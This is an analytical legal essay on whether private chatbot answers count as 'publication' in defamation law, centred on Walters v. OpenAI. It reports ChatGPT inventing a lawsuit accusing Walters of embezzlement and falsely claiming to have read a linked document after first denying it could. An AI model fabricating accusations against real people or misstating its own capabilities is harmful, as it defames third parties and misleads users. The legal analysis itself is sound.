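# Whether a chatbot answer seen by one person can be published or cause legal harm

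## What publication means in defamation law, and how a chatbot answer fits

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. It is called libel when the statement is written and slander when it is spoken. A claim also requires what lawyers call publication, which has become awkward to apply since late 2022, when ChatGPT and similar chatbots began answering whatever people typed. Some of those answers contain false accusations of crimes or misconduct against real people. Often, one user reads the accusation in a chat session and never passes it on. Such an answer is a private output, and the question is whether it can count as a publication.

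In March 2023 Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about some people in the news. According to CJR, a magazine about journalism, one answer said that a public figure, whom Volokh calls only R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it included a Reuters quotation as support. ChatGPT had invented both the plea and the quotation. Further prompts produced false sexual harassment accusations against several law professors. Volokh later wrote a long article about the legal consequences, but even if he had told nobody about the answer, the traditional rule suggests that R.R. could prove publication. The other elements of a defamation claim would be harder to prove.

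Chatbots make this kind of mistake because of how they produce text. Each one runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up R.R.'s court record. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attributes errors to the model filling gaps where reliable information is missing, sometimes with made-up facts, sources or entire stories. A false statement that a model generates and presents as fact is called a hallucination. Volokh explained on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, that fake quotations arise in the same way, because the software treated an opening quotation mark as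 one more token and then added whatever seemed likely to follow it (Frazier and Volokh, 2025).

A chatbot can state a falsehood that does not appear in its training text. Microsoft's Bing produced a summary about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, followed by "however" and a statement that he had been sentenced to eighteen years for seditious conspiracy. That sentence belonged to another man with almost the same name. The information about each man was accurate, but combining it falsely presented the educator as a convicted criminal. He sued, and the case was sent to arbitration in October 2024.

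Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. The wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any update to the model can change the answer too. The next person to ask about R.R. might see the same guilty plea, a different crime or nothing bad.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers list four elements of a US defamation claim: publication to a third party (anyone other than the speaker and the person the statement describes), a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, fault, and harm to reputation. States list the elements differently. In *Sleepy's LLC v. Select Comfort* (2018), the Second Circuit listed seven for New York, including that no privilege protects the speaker.

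The statement must have a defamatory meaning, so a reader could reasonably take it as fact and it would damage the person's reputation. An obvious joke fails this test. Arguments about warnings such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" mostly concern this requirement too, because they are about how a reader would understand the words rather than whether anyone read them.

Defamation law has two main levels of fault, negligence and actual malice. A private person who can prove actual loss usually needs to show only negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable publisher or developer would. Public officials and public figures must show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not part of the test. The Supreme Court imposed the actual malice standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964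 so that fear of lawsuits would not silence the press.

Having only one reader makes harm much harder for a plaintiff to prove, because a private output seldom drives away customers as a newspaper story may. At common law, according to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a plaintiff facing a plainly defamatory statement had to prove a financial loss or fall into a category that allowed presumed damages, meaning compensation without proof of a specific loss. Presumed damages have since become harder to get. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers note that on matters of public concern, even a private person may now need to prove actual malice to receive them. A review of Volokh's article on Jotwell, a site where law professors assess new scholarship, points to a 2023 proposal that would limit plaintiffs without specific evidence of harm to nominal damages. Under such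 a rule, R.R. could prove every element of defamation and still receive only a token sum, such as one dollar.

### One reader is enough

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than the person it defames, and it need not reach the public. American courts rely on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Volokh's post *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes section 577 of the Restatement, which defines publication as communicating defamatory matter "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed". New Jersey judges give juries the same rule in New Jersey Courts' *Charge 3.11B*, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the statement reached "a person or persons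 other than the plaintiff".

The phrase about intention and negligence refers to the act of communicating. Whether the speaker knew the statement was false is a separate question of fault. In the Restatement's illustration, a writer has not published a note if someone unexpectedly finds it in a desk, but has published it if he carelessly left it where others could see it. A company running a chatbot is in a worse position than either writer because it intends the answer to reach whoever asked, even though no employee chose the words.

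In *Pullman v Hill and Co*, an English appeal from 1891, Lord Esher held that a writer who shows a letter to a clerk for copying has published it. New York's highest court considered a similar question forty years later in *Ostrowe v. Lee*. A man had mailed a letter accusing its recipient of larceny, and the only other person who had read it was the stenographer who typed it from his dictation. Cardozo (1931) called publication "a term of art" and said that a writing is not published if only its subject reads it, but is published if anyone else does, whether a telegraph operator, a printer's compositor or a copyist.

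Cardozo tested the conclusion with a hypothetical. Suppose the writer dictates the accusation solely to turn the stenographer against the victim, and tells her to keep and read it. If dictation is not publication, the victim may have no remedy even though the writer has done the harm he intended. The example helps explain why the size of the audience never mattered much, since the harm depends on who the reader is.

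Other traditional examples of publication to one person include letters to someone about to marry, alleging misconduct by the intended spouse, and a former employer telling a prospective one that an applicant stole from petty cash. Volokh observed on the podcast that courts still see the second kind. Such claims have generally been limited by privilege, a defence that protects certain good-faith communications between people with a proper reason to share information. A former boss who gives an honest but mistaken reference has still published it, but may well escape liability because of privilege.

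Some related legal claims do require a wide audience. A suit for public disclosure of private facts needs "publicity", roughly communication to the public at large or to so many people that the matter is bound to become public knowledge. *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977) distinguishes this from publication in libel, for which communication to any one third person is enough. The intuition that a chat window cannot "publish" anything seems to come largely from confusing the two. The American Law Institute is now rewriting these rules. In 2026 its members voted to approve a first chapter on defamation for the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, including a section on what constitutes publication.

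### Volokh's argument and the personalised-reply objection

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, analysed AI companies' liability under existing US law. Defamation law has always covered one-to-one writings and conversations. A chatbot's answer to a user about someone else is a one-to-one writing, so it is no defence that each answer goes to a single person.

Even if a wider audience should matter, the accusation may still reach one, because many people could ask about R.R. over several months and each receive some version of it. US copyright law already treats a transmission as public when members of the public receive it in separate places at different times. A web page is likewise considered public even though people visit it at different times.

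The objection is that a chatbot generates each answer on request for one person and may never repeat it in the same words, which is very different from issuing a statement. Lawyers at the firm Benesch ask whether the platform, the user or no one has published text that exists only because a user typed a specific prompt. OpenAI made a related argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, that ChatGPT is a drafting tool. The Georgia court let the case proceed without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

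The argument that a chatbot answer is not published because it is personalised looks weak. A job reference is also a reply to one person's question, worded for that person and never repeated, and it is a standard example of publication. If varying the wording were a defence, someone could avoid liability by telling a defamatory story slightly differently to each listener. Variation does matter for proof, because a plaintiff who sees a false answer cannot assume that another user saw it too.

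Benesch's question has more force, because whether a private answer counts as published depends on who the speaker is. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers say one user may be enough if the platform, and not the person who typed the prompt, counts as the speaker. If the user were the speaker, a user who kept the output private would be reading their own words, and there would be no third party. Anyone who repeats a hallucination to others can be liable for repeating it, and a Dallas Bar Association (2026) article predicts that future plaintiffs will consider suing the people who wrote the prompts or republished the output, alongside or instead of the AI company.

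### Four kinds of "unpublished" answer

People call a chatbot answer unpublished in at least four situations, and the law does not treat them alike.

A statement is not published if nobody reads it, as when a user closes the tab before the answer appears or a business's software stores thousands of chatbot answers in a file that no one opens. Federal courts have also had to consider this point in suits over false credit records. Cardozo required that someone have "read and understood" the writing, which suggests that a second computer program processing the text would not count as a reader either. An employee of the AI company who reads the chat log might count under Cardozo's reasoning about the stenographer. But some American courts have refused to count a typist who works for the same corporation as the writer, on the theory that the corporation was communicating only with itself.

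People also ask chatbots about themselves. If R.R. does this and no one else sees the answer, a defamation claim fails because there is no third party. Volokh explained on the podcast that "you can't damage your own reputation with yourself", since you know the accusation is false. R.R.'s distress may be real, and R.R. now has good reason to worry about what other users are seeing, but that worry does not prove that anyone else has seen the accusation.

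Once one person other than its subject has read the answer, it has been published, and the remaining issues are defamatory meaning, fault and harm. The harm depends on how that reader reacts, and a reader who dismisses the accusation may cause none. The Jotwell reviewer thinks a private person would have a strong claim if an employer rejected them because of a hallucination the employer's query produced. An applicant can lose the job even if the employer is not convinced. Volokh imagines an employer who thinks the accusation has a 60 percent chance of being true and avoids the risk by hiring a candidate who faces no such accusation.

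In the last situation, many readers each receive a similar answer in a separate session. No one has posted the answer, yet the total audience could exceed a newspaper's. The legal test for publication is easy to meet here, but evidence of harm can be hard to get. The Jotwell reviewer describes a private person who learns from a friend that a certain query brings up a defamatory hallucination, but doesn't know which neighbours or colleagues have seen it. The friend has read it, so there has been publication, but the plaintiff can't identify anyone who thought worse of them as a result. AI companies may hold the missing evidence because, as Volokh pointed out, they sometimes keep logs of who ran which queries. A plaintiff whose case proceeds far enough can demand those logs.

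It is also unclear whether these answers count as one publication or many. Courts usually treat one edition of a newspaper as a single publication, however many copies it sells, so a plaintiff gets one lawsuit and one deadline for bringing it. That rule does not obviously apply to a thousand answers that a model generates separately, in slightly different words.

### When the plaintiff prompts the answer

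A person who suspects that a chatbot is producing lies about them can query it to find out, and may be tempted to manufacture a defamation case by doing so. Typing the query personally is not publication, because the plaintiff is then the only reader. Asking a lawyer or an investigator to type it might be. The best guide is a dispute between mattress companies.

Sleepy's, a New York retailer, sold a line of Select Comfort's adjustable air beds. Sales were disappointing, and Sleepy's began to suspect that staff in Select Comfort's own shops were disparaging it. From late 2006 it sent in "secret shoppers", employees and others posing as customers, who reported hearing that Sleepy's beds sat in warehouses gathering dust mites and that the company would not honour its warranties. After the first visits, Sleepy's chief executive told colleagues on a recorded call that this might be "an enormous,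 fabulous lawsuit", and he ordered more visits.

When Sleepy's sued for slander, a trial judge held that statements made only to the company's own representatives had reached no third party. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2018. Courts in some states share the trial judge's view, but New York's intermediate courts treat a plaintiff's agent as a third party, so a statement made to the agent is published. A New Yorker whose lawyer queries the chatbot could therefore probably show publication, though someone in another state might not be able to.

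The bigger obstacle is consent. A person who agrees to the making of a defamatory statement cannot sue over it, and deliberately eliciting the statement can count as agreement. In *Sleepy's v. Select Comfort*, an earlier appeal in the same dispute, Leval (2015) set out a sliding scale for New York. It runs from someone who suspects defamation and asks in order to find out, which is not consent, to a plaintiff who is nearly certain of the answer and asks in order to sue. Leval added that one investigation can move along the scale, with early visits a genuine inquiry and later ones a trap. According to Midpage, a case-summary service, the trial court eventually found that Sleepy's had consented to the remaining statements as well.

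The scale applies fairly directly to chatbots. Someone who hears a rumour about a false answer and asks a lawyer to check is making an honest inquiry. But if they have already seen the accusation and have the lawyer run the prompt another forty times and collect screenshots, they look a lot like the chief executive on the conference call.

Those forty screenshots might still be useful. Leval pointed out that elicited statements can serve as evidence of a habit. If salespeople reliably disparaged Sleepy's when a shopper asked, they had probably done so to real customers, and Sleepy's could seek damages for those conversations. The inference is weaker with a chatbot, because answers vary from run to run and the model may have changed since. A plaintiff would want to show how often an ordinary question produces the accusation on the version running at the time, and then to find people who had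 asked it.

### Is the output the company's statement at all?

All of this assumes that somebody has made a statement. No one at OpenAI wrote that R.R. pleaded guilty, believed it, or had even thought about it. Some scholars would therefore end the analysis before reaching the question of publication.

The most radical doubt is whether chatbot output means anything. The course notes *AI and Defamation* ask students whether it is just the product of "purely digital processes, with no semantic meaning". In *The Defamation Machine*, James Grimmelmann takes seriously the question of whether an AI can produce meaning or have knowledge, but adds that lawyers are free to reject philosophers' answers. Lawyers have long treated corporations as persons capable of defamation, though corporations have no minds either. Cardozo's opinion may offer a better reply. He wrote that any symbol, including pictures,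 hieroglyphics and shorthand, can carry a libel so long as the person reading it can understand it. If the reader's understanding supplies the meaning, the machine's internal processes hardly matter for the publication element.

Peter Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, makes the narrower argument that a system designed to be able to say almost anything does not convey its maker's message, just as a child's remarks don't express the parents' views. He argues that the answer is not the user's speech either. His subject is the First Amendment, and he concludes that such outputs are not protected speech in the ordinary way. An AI company that used this argument in a libel case would give up its best constitutional objection to regulation of the output, which is that the output is the company's own speech.

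Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, takes the opposite view, that the First Amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exceptions, including defamation. On this view, the company is answerable because its product generated the words and the company delivered them. The absence of a human author matters when deciding fault, which depends on what people at the company knew or what a careful developer would have done. A company that does nothing after receiving proof that its chatbot is calling R.R. a felon is in a very different position from one that has never heard of R.R.

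Authorship tests from copyright law suggest that a chatbot's answer has no author. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes a test based on predictability: the more an output follows from a person's choices, the more that person is its author. A user who asks a neutral question about R.R. could not have predicted the guilty plea, and neither could the company. But the Jotwell reviewer, agreeing with Volokh, argues that owning a work is separate from being responsible for circulating a statement, so a statement that no one can copyright can still be libel.

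Outside defamation, companies have had little success denying responsibility for their software. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* cites a Canadian decision against Air Canada that rejected the idea that an AI tool is a separate entity responsible for itself. Publication law seems likely to reach the same result, because section 577 refers to communicating and does not mention composing. A company that builds a chatbot, runs it and sends its answers to users is communicating in the ordinary sense. Cardozo's typist is an imperfect precedent, though, because she typed words her employer had chosen, and no one chose the chatbot's words. The first major ruling of 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, did not settle the matter. Google had assumed, for purposes of its motion, that an AI output "can be defamatory", and the Delaware judge proceeded on that assumption without endorsing it (Adams,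 2026).

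## Walters v. OpenAI, where the only reader did not believe the answer

Google did not contest the point in Delaware, at least in its first motion. OpenAI did contest it in Georgia in 2023, in what appears to be the first lawsuit over a chatbot's defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes on gun rights. ChatGPT had generated a false embezzlement accusation against him in one journalist's chat. The journalist never printed it, and Walters lost the case in May 2025. The detailed accounts of the ruling give reasons other than the one in at least one news report, which said he lost because a private output is not a publication.

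### The exchange of 3 May 2023

The journalist was Frederick Riehl, who edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group. He and Walters had been friends for more than a decade. On 3 May 2023 SAF sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigations of the group. Riehl received a press release that day with a link to the complaint that opened the lawsuit, so he knew roughly what the case was about before he asked ChatGPT anything.

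OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on the chat logs and on Riehl's deposition, his sworn testimony before trial. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which was accurate. He then started a new chat, pasted only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant.

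Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not open web pages and whose training data ended in September 2021. When he first entered the document's address, the reply was that ChatGPT had no internet access and could not read documents, and that he should consult a lawyer. He entered the address again, with no other text. This time the reply contained an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of SAF. Riehl asked whether ChatGPT could read the link. The reply was yes, and it named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

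The two chats differed because the prompt in the first chat included the text of the complaint, while the second gave the model little more than a web address containing SAF's initials and the word "Complaint". The model then generated something that might plausibly be found at that address.

Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters and then for the whole complaint, and it invented both. According to the invented paragraph, Walters had been SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer since at least 2012 and had manipulated bank statements to hide his thefts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reproduces the paragraph from Walters's court papers. Walters had never held either post. Riehl looked up the case number on the invented complaint and found that it belonged to an unrelated case.

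Riehl could see at once that this was not the complaint he had asked about, and he knew that Walters did not run SAF's finances. He searched online for an embezzlement accusation and found nothing. But he did not dismiss the output entirely. Some of ChatGPT's replies suggested that it had more access than it had admitted to. In one, it claimed it could analyse publicly accessible files on the internet, and in another, it described the contents of a folder on SAF's website as needing a login. Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files and was describing that.

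Riehl asked his business partner, Brian Johnson, who thought the accusation could be true and suggested checking with Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF and the supposed plaintiff. Gottlieb told Riehl that it was completely made up. When Riehl went back to the chat and asked for an explanation, ChatGPT's output still described the document as a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters.

The next day Riehl and Walters each re-entered Riehl's exact prompts. Walters's name did not appear in either chat, and Riehl got a different nonexistent lawsuit with different parties. Walters later admitted that he knew of no other occasion on which the accusation had come up, so the only evidence of publication was one chat session with one subscriber. Riehl discussed the story with Johnson, Gottlieb and Walters, but he never repeated it as true. Walters sued on 5 June 2023 over what ChatGPT had communicated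 to Riehl.

### OpenAI's argument that it had published nothing

After the case went to federal court and back, OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss it in November 2023. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) contains the most developed argument that a chatbot's answer to its user is not a publication.

OpenAI based its argument on its terms of use, which Riehl had accepted when he opened his account and again when he bought a subscription. Under them, a user's "content" includes both what the user types and what ChatGPT returns, and OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user. A separate policy requires a human to take responsibility for any output the user publishes. OpenAI concluded that Riehl was the owner and author of a draft, and that a tool that helps people write their own content does not publish it to them,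 any more than a word processor's spellchecker does.

The spellchecker comparison leaves out where the accusation came from. A spellchecker corrects words the writer has supplied, but Riehl had supplied a web address, with no mention of Walters or embezzlement. The comparison fits his first chat better, since there he pasted in a text and got back a shorter version.

Riehl's ownership of the output also adds little to the argument, because ownership determines who may reuse the text, while publication depends on who communicated it to whom. OpenAI's policy uses "publish" in the everyday sense of releasing something to the public, but in defamation law the word also covers the earlier step of communicating the text to Riehl. A contract between OpenAI and Riehl can divide responsibility between them, but it is hard to see how it could remove a claim that belongs to Walters. OpenAI pointed out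 that Walters had accepted the same terms, but he did so as a user of ChatGPT, which is different from agreeing to be accused of crimes in someone else's chat.

OpenAI then relied on a Georgia rule about communications inside an organisation, which is related to the rule that some American courts use to avoid counting a corporation's own typist as a reader. In *Kurtz v. Williams* (1988), the Georgia Court of Appeals held that a statement is not published when it stays within a corporation or association and reaches someone whose duty or authority gives them a reason to receive it. OpenAI argued that Riehl was in that position because he received the output only through his contract with the company. This stretches the rule a long way, because Riehl was a customer. If paying for a service and accepting its terms made him an insider, a newspaper could make its subscribers insiders in the same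 way, and nothing it sent them would count as published.

The closest precedent was *Murray v. ILG Technologies*, a 2020 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Georgia. In OpenAI's account, applicants to the Georgia Bar sued a software company whose program had wrongly reported to the Bar that they had failed its exam. The Bar had posted the results online. The court ruled for the company, holding that the program's output to the Bar either was not a publication or fell under the exception for internal communications.

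*Murray* was a better authority than the spellchecker comparison because it applied Georgia law to a false statement that software had delivered to a customer. But even as OpenAI described it, its facts were rather different from those in *Walters*. The Bar had contracted for software to use on its own exam, so an error in the results looks a lot like an error in the Bar's internal records. Riehl asked a service that OpenAI ran about a document, and it returned an accusation against someone with no connection to that document. Georgia judges also do not have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of Georgia law, as Walters's lawyer later noted when OpenAI cited other federal decisions.

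OpenAI also described Riehl's role inconsistently. When arguing that nobody had believed the accusation, it called him the only third party to whom, according to Walters's allegations, it had made the statements. A few pages later, it argued that he was the author and that there was no third party.

In a very short reply on publication, Walters's lawyer wrote that under Georgia law, a statement is published once it reaches "any person other than the party libeled", and that Riehl was such a person. This is Cardozo's rule. OpenAI had also cited a Georgia decision that defined publication as communication to another person, so the two sides agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether a ChatGPT subscriber counts as another person. Walters also argued that OpenAI's points were matters for discovery, the stage at which the parties gather evidence, and did not justify ending the case at the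 start.

Judge Tracie Cason heard arguments in December 2023 and refused to dismiss the case the following month. Cason (2024), in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, gave no reasons, stating only that she had considered the arguments, the file and the law. Eugene Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, presumed that she had agreed with much of Walters's response.

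That is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to know how much of the response Cason accepted. OpenAI had argued that the lack of publication was enough by itself to defeat the claim as a matter of law, so a judge who agreed would presumably have ended the case there. But she may have thought only that the argument depended on evidence about the terms and how Riehl had used the tool, and that OpenAI could raise it again later. The order counts somewhat against the drafting-tool argument but does not reject it.

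OpenAI barely raised the publication argument again. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) reports that it took over the defence after the motion to dismiss failed. In the summary judgment brief a year later, OpenAI addressed publication in the last footnote, where it cited the trial court's decision in *Murray* and remarked that the court "need not reach this issue". By then OpenAI had Riehl's and Walters's depositions, which offered easier ways to win.

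### Why Walters lost

Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim on its own: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

Cason held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she relied on ChatGPT's replies disclaiming internet access and giving its knowledge cutoff, and on OpenAI's general warnings about errors. OpenAI had placed those warnings in its terms of use, on the login screen and directly below the text box. Riehl had also seen what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before, and he admitted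 that after about an hour and a half of further research he knew this one was false.

Cason began the analysis of fault with negligence. In Georgia, the profession largely sets the standard of care, and a plaintiff normally needs an expert to prove that standard, but Walters had none. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that every major language model makes such errors, that no company had eliminated them, and that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reported that Walters's lawyer argued at the hearing that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that this would be strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been, because no developer could then run a language model without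 paying for every mistake.

That reasoning seems right but incomplete. Knowing that a product sometimes makes errors can't be negligence by itself, or every newspaper would be negligent. But whether a careful company would have added more checks on answers that accuse named people of crimes is a factual question, and Walters offered no evidence on it.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. His programme attracted 1.2 million listeners in each fifteen-minute segment, and she found him to be at least a limited-purpose public figure, someone who counts as public only on the subjects he has chosen to campaign on. Walters argued that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented one, and that a defendant can't make someone a public figure by creating the controversy. The argument failed, apparently because Cason defined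 the subject more broadly, as gun rights and the Second Amendment.

Both sides then used the disclaimers as evidence about OpenAI's state of mind. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that a company that keeps warning people about false output must know it is circulating falsehoods. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI replied that the warnings showed care. It added that actual malice concerns the particular statement, and that nobody at the company had known about the accusation before Riehl saw it. Cason agreed with OpenAI, citing its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings about those that remained.

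Cason also found that Walters could not recover damages. He had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had told friends that the lawsuit was bringing him huge publicity. He still asked for presumed damages, which are traditionally available for a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that his own admission had rebutted the presumption. She also ruled out punitive damages, because Georgia requires a plaintiff seeking them to ask for a correction before suing, and Walters had not. He argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not use a later chat to retract something that had appeared in an earlier one.

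One of Walters's arguments for damages relied on the small size of the audience. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a case about a false credit report sent to five subscribers, the US Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice because the report was not a matter of public concern. Walters pointed out that the accusation against him had gone to only one subscriber. If that made it a private matter, he could recover presumed damages without proving actual malice. Cason treated the accusation as a matter of public concern, presumably because of its subject. The argument might still work for a plaintiff who is not a broadcaster and is falsely accused of something unrelated to politics.

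### Did the court rule on publication?

No detailed account of the ruling mentions a holding on publication. Haynes Boone lists publication among OpenAI's arguments in its failed motion to dismiss, but not among the grounds for summary judgment. Gibson Dunn, another law firm on OpenAI's team, discussed factual meaning, fault and damages when it announced the victory. If the firm had won the first ruling that a chatbot does not publish to its users, it would almost certainly have said so.

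*US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, from the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench, gives a different account. It reports that the court found it critical that Riehl had not published or relied on the output, so the output could not meet the publication requirement. It quotes nothing from the order to support this, though it does quote Cason's conclusion that the lack of defamatory meaning "alone is sufficient" for judgment in OpenAI's favour. It also calls Walters a plaintiff in the invented lawsuit, when he was the defendant, so it is not entirely reliable on details.

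The most likely explanation is that the two senses of "publish" got mixed up. Riehl published no article, which clearly helped OpenAI, because an article might have given Walters some damages to claim. But the publication that mattered for the lawsuit was OpenAI's communication to Riehl, which happened whether or not he wrote about it. If an audience of one had been the problem, Cason would have had little reason to ask how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would understand the output. Her approach is consistent with the accusation having been published to Riehl, but it doesn't prove that she thought so, because judges often skip one element of a claim when another is enough to decide it.

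### Disclaimers, disbelief and the neighbourhood gossip

The ruling on defamatory meaning could affect many people besides Walters. OpenAI had argued that Riehl did not believe the accusation and that no reasonable user could take it as fact after so many warnings. The first argument applies only to Riehl's chat, but the second could protect the company in nearly every case, because every user sees the warning below the text box.

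Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying that it may not be true. If adding plenty of disclaimers were enough to avoid liability, his lawyer wrote, "the law of libel would be very different indeed". The comparison is a good one because someone who hears the gossip's story still learns of the accusation and may act on it while unsure whether it is true. The employer in Volokh's example likewise passes over an applicant because of an accusation that is 60 percent likely to be true. A warning label might lower that figure to 30 percent, but the employer could still reject the applicant.

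Courts excuse some false statements because no one would take them literally. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, compares OpenAI's defence to the case in which the Reverend Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over an obscene parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine. But readers can recognise a parody from its content, whereas ChatGPT's output looked like a summary of a legal complaint, followed by what looked like the complaint. Walters cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia appeals decision under which labelling a book a novel does not protect the author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events in the plaintiff's life.

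OpenAI's precedents on cautionary language help it less than they first appear to. In one, an investor predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud at a company, so a reader could tell which claim was uncertain. OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" applies to every sentence ChatGPT generates, so it doesn't help the reader tell the false ones from the true ones.

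OpenAI had a stronger point about the replies specific to Riehl's request. They included a warning that ChatGPT could not open the link, and later one that its information ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit existed. A reader should heavily discount a detailed account that comes with such warnings. But ChatGPT also produced a claim to have read the document. Riehl testified that he stopped believing the warning about internet access because later replies were so convincing, and Walters complained that OpenAI had never shown this to be unreasonable.

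The two sides also disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI quoted his deposition testimony that he knew immediately the output was "wrong" and "nonsensical". Walters listed more than forty passages from the same deposition suggesting otherwise, including Riehl's statements that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". The testimony is less contradictory than it looks, because Riehl knew straight away that he was not reading a summary of SAF's complaint against Ferguson, but learned only when he spoke to Gottlieb that nobody had accused Walters of embezzlement.

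That should have been awkward for OpenAI, because a judge considering summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Cason seems to avoid the difficulty by writing, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". Riehl did verify it, so on this view it doesn't matter what he suspected while doing so.

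People mostly check accusations they think might be true, so a reader who calls the alleged victim of a theft to ask whether it happened has taken the accusation seriously. Riehl could clear his friend quickly because he had the real complaint and knew the man who had supposedly sued. An employer or landlord looking up a stranger has no such document or contact, and may find it easier to move on to the next applicant than to investigate.

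Understanding an accusation is also different from believing it. OpenAI quoted a comment in the Restatement, under which a statement is not defamatory if its recipient did not understand it in a defamatory sense. But Riehl did understand that the output accused Walters of stealing. OpenAI had other authorities, from New Jersey and the federal courts, holding that there is no defamation when no recipient believes the statement. It may make more sense to treat disbelief as a question of harm, since a person's reputation suffers little if the only reader thinks no worse of them. Walters would have lost on that basis as well. Whether disbelief goes to defamatory meaning or to harm would matter to someone whose reader half-believed the accusation, because a claim that fails on defamatory meaning ends before anyone considers what the reader did next.

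Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, had no sympathy for Walters and thought he should have dropped the case once he admitted he had suffered no harm. But Goldman also wrote that if OpenAI's disclaimers are sufficient to defeat liability, "then this litigation genre is moot". He was uneasy about measuring negligence by industry practice, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard by which courts will judge it, while smaller developers may be unable to keep up. He also read the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucinations rules out actual malice altogether. AEI was more approving because it thought the outcome rewards companies for being open about their products' flaws.

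The narrower reading of the ruling is easier to defend. Cason's test was about a reader in Riehl's position, an experienced user who knew the subject and had already received a reply stating that ChatGPT could not read the document. Without those facts, the result would depend entirely on the standard warnings, and Walters's gossip comparison would be very hard to answer.

### What a county court's ruling can settle

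The Superior Court of Gwinnett County is a trial court, so its judgment does not bind other judges, even in Georgia. It decides only the dispute between Walters and OpenAI, subject to any appeal, and Walters's lawyer said afterwards that they were considering their options. Other judges can follow Judge Cason's reasoning if they find it persuasive, and lawyers for AI companies will cite it because hers was the first such case to reach judgment. Fourteen months later, a Delaware court nonetheless refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

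Because the judgment rests on three independent grounds, the result is more secure than any one of them. An appeals court could have upheld it solely because Walters admitted that he had not been harmed, without addressing the disclaimers. The negligence finding depends on a record in which only one side had an expert, so another plaintiff with better evidence could get a different result against OpenAI.

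Some of the reasoning also depends on how ChatGPT worked in 2023. Cason gave weight to ChatGPT's warning that it could not open the link. A chatbot that searches the web and cites sources gives no such warning, and the sources may well make a false statement more convincing. OpenAI's general disclaimers would still apply, but a court would have to decide whether they are enough without the other facts that helped OpenAI in Walters.

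Other judges are most likely to borrow the point about strict liability, that a hallucination does not prove negligence merely because the developer knew that hallucinations happen. That point doesn't depend on Riehl's scepticism or on Walters's fame. The drafting-tool argument was tested much less. Cason declined without explanation to end the case on that argument in 2024, and she decided the case on other grounds in 2025, so the next company sued over a private answer can still try it.

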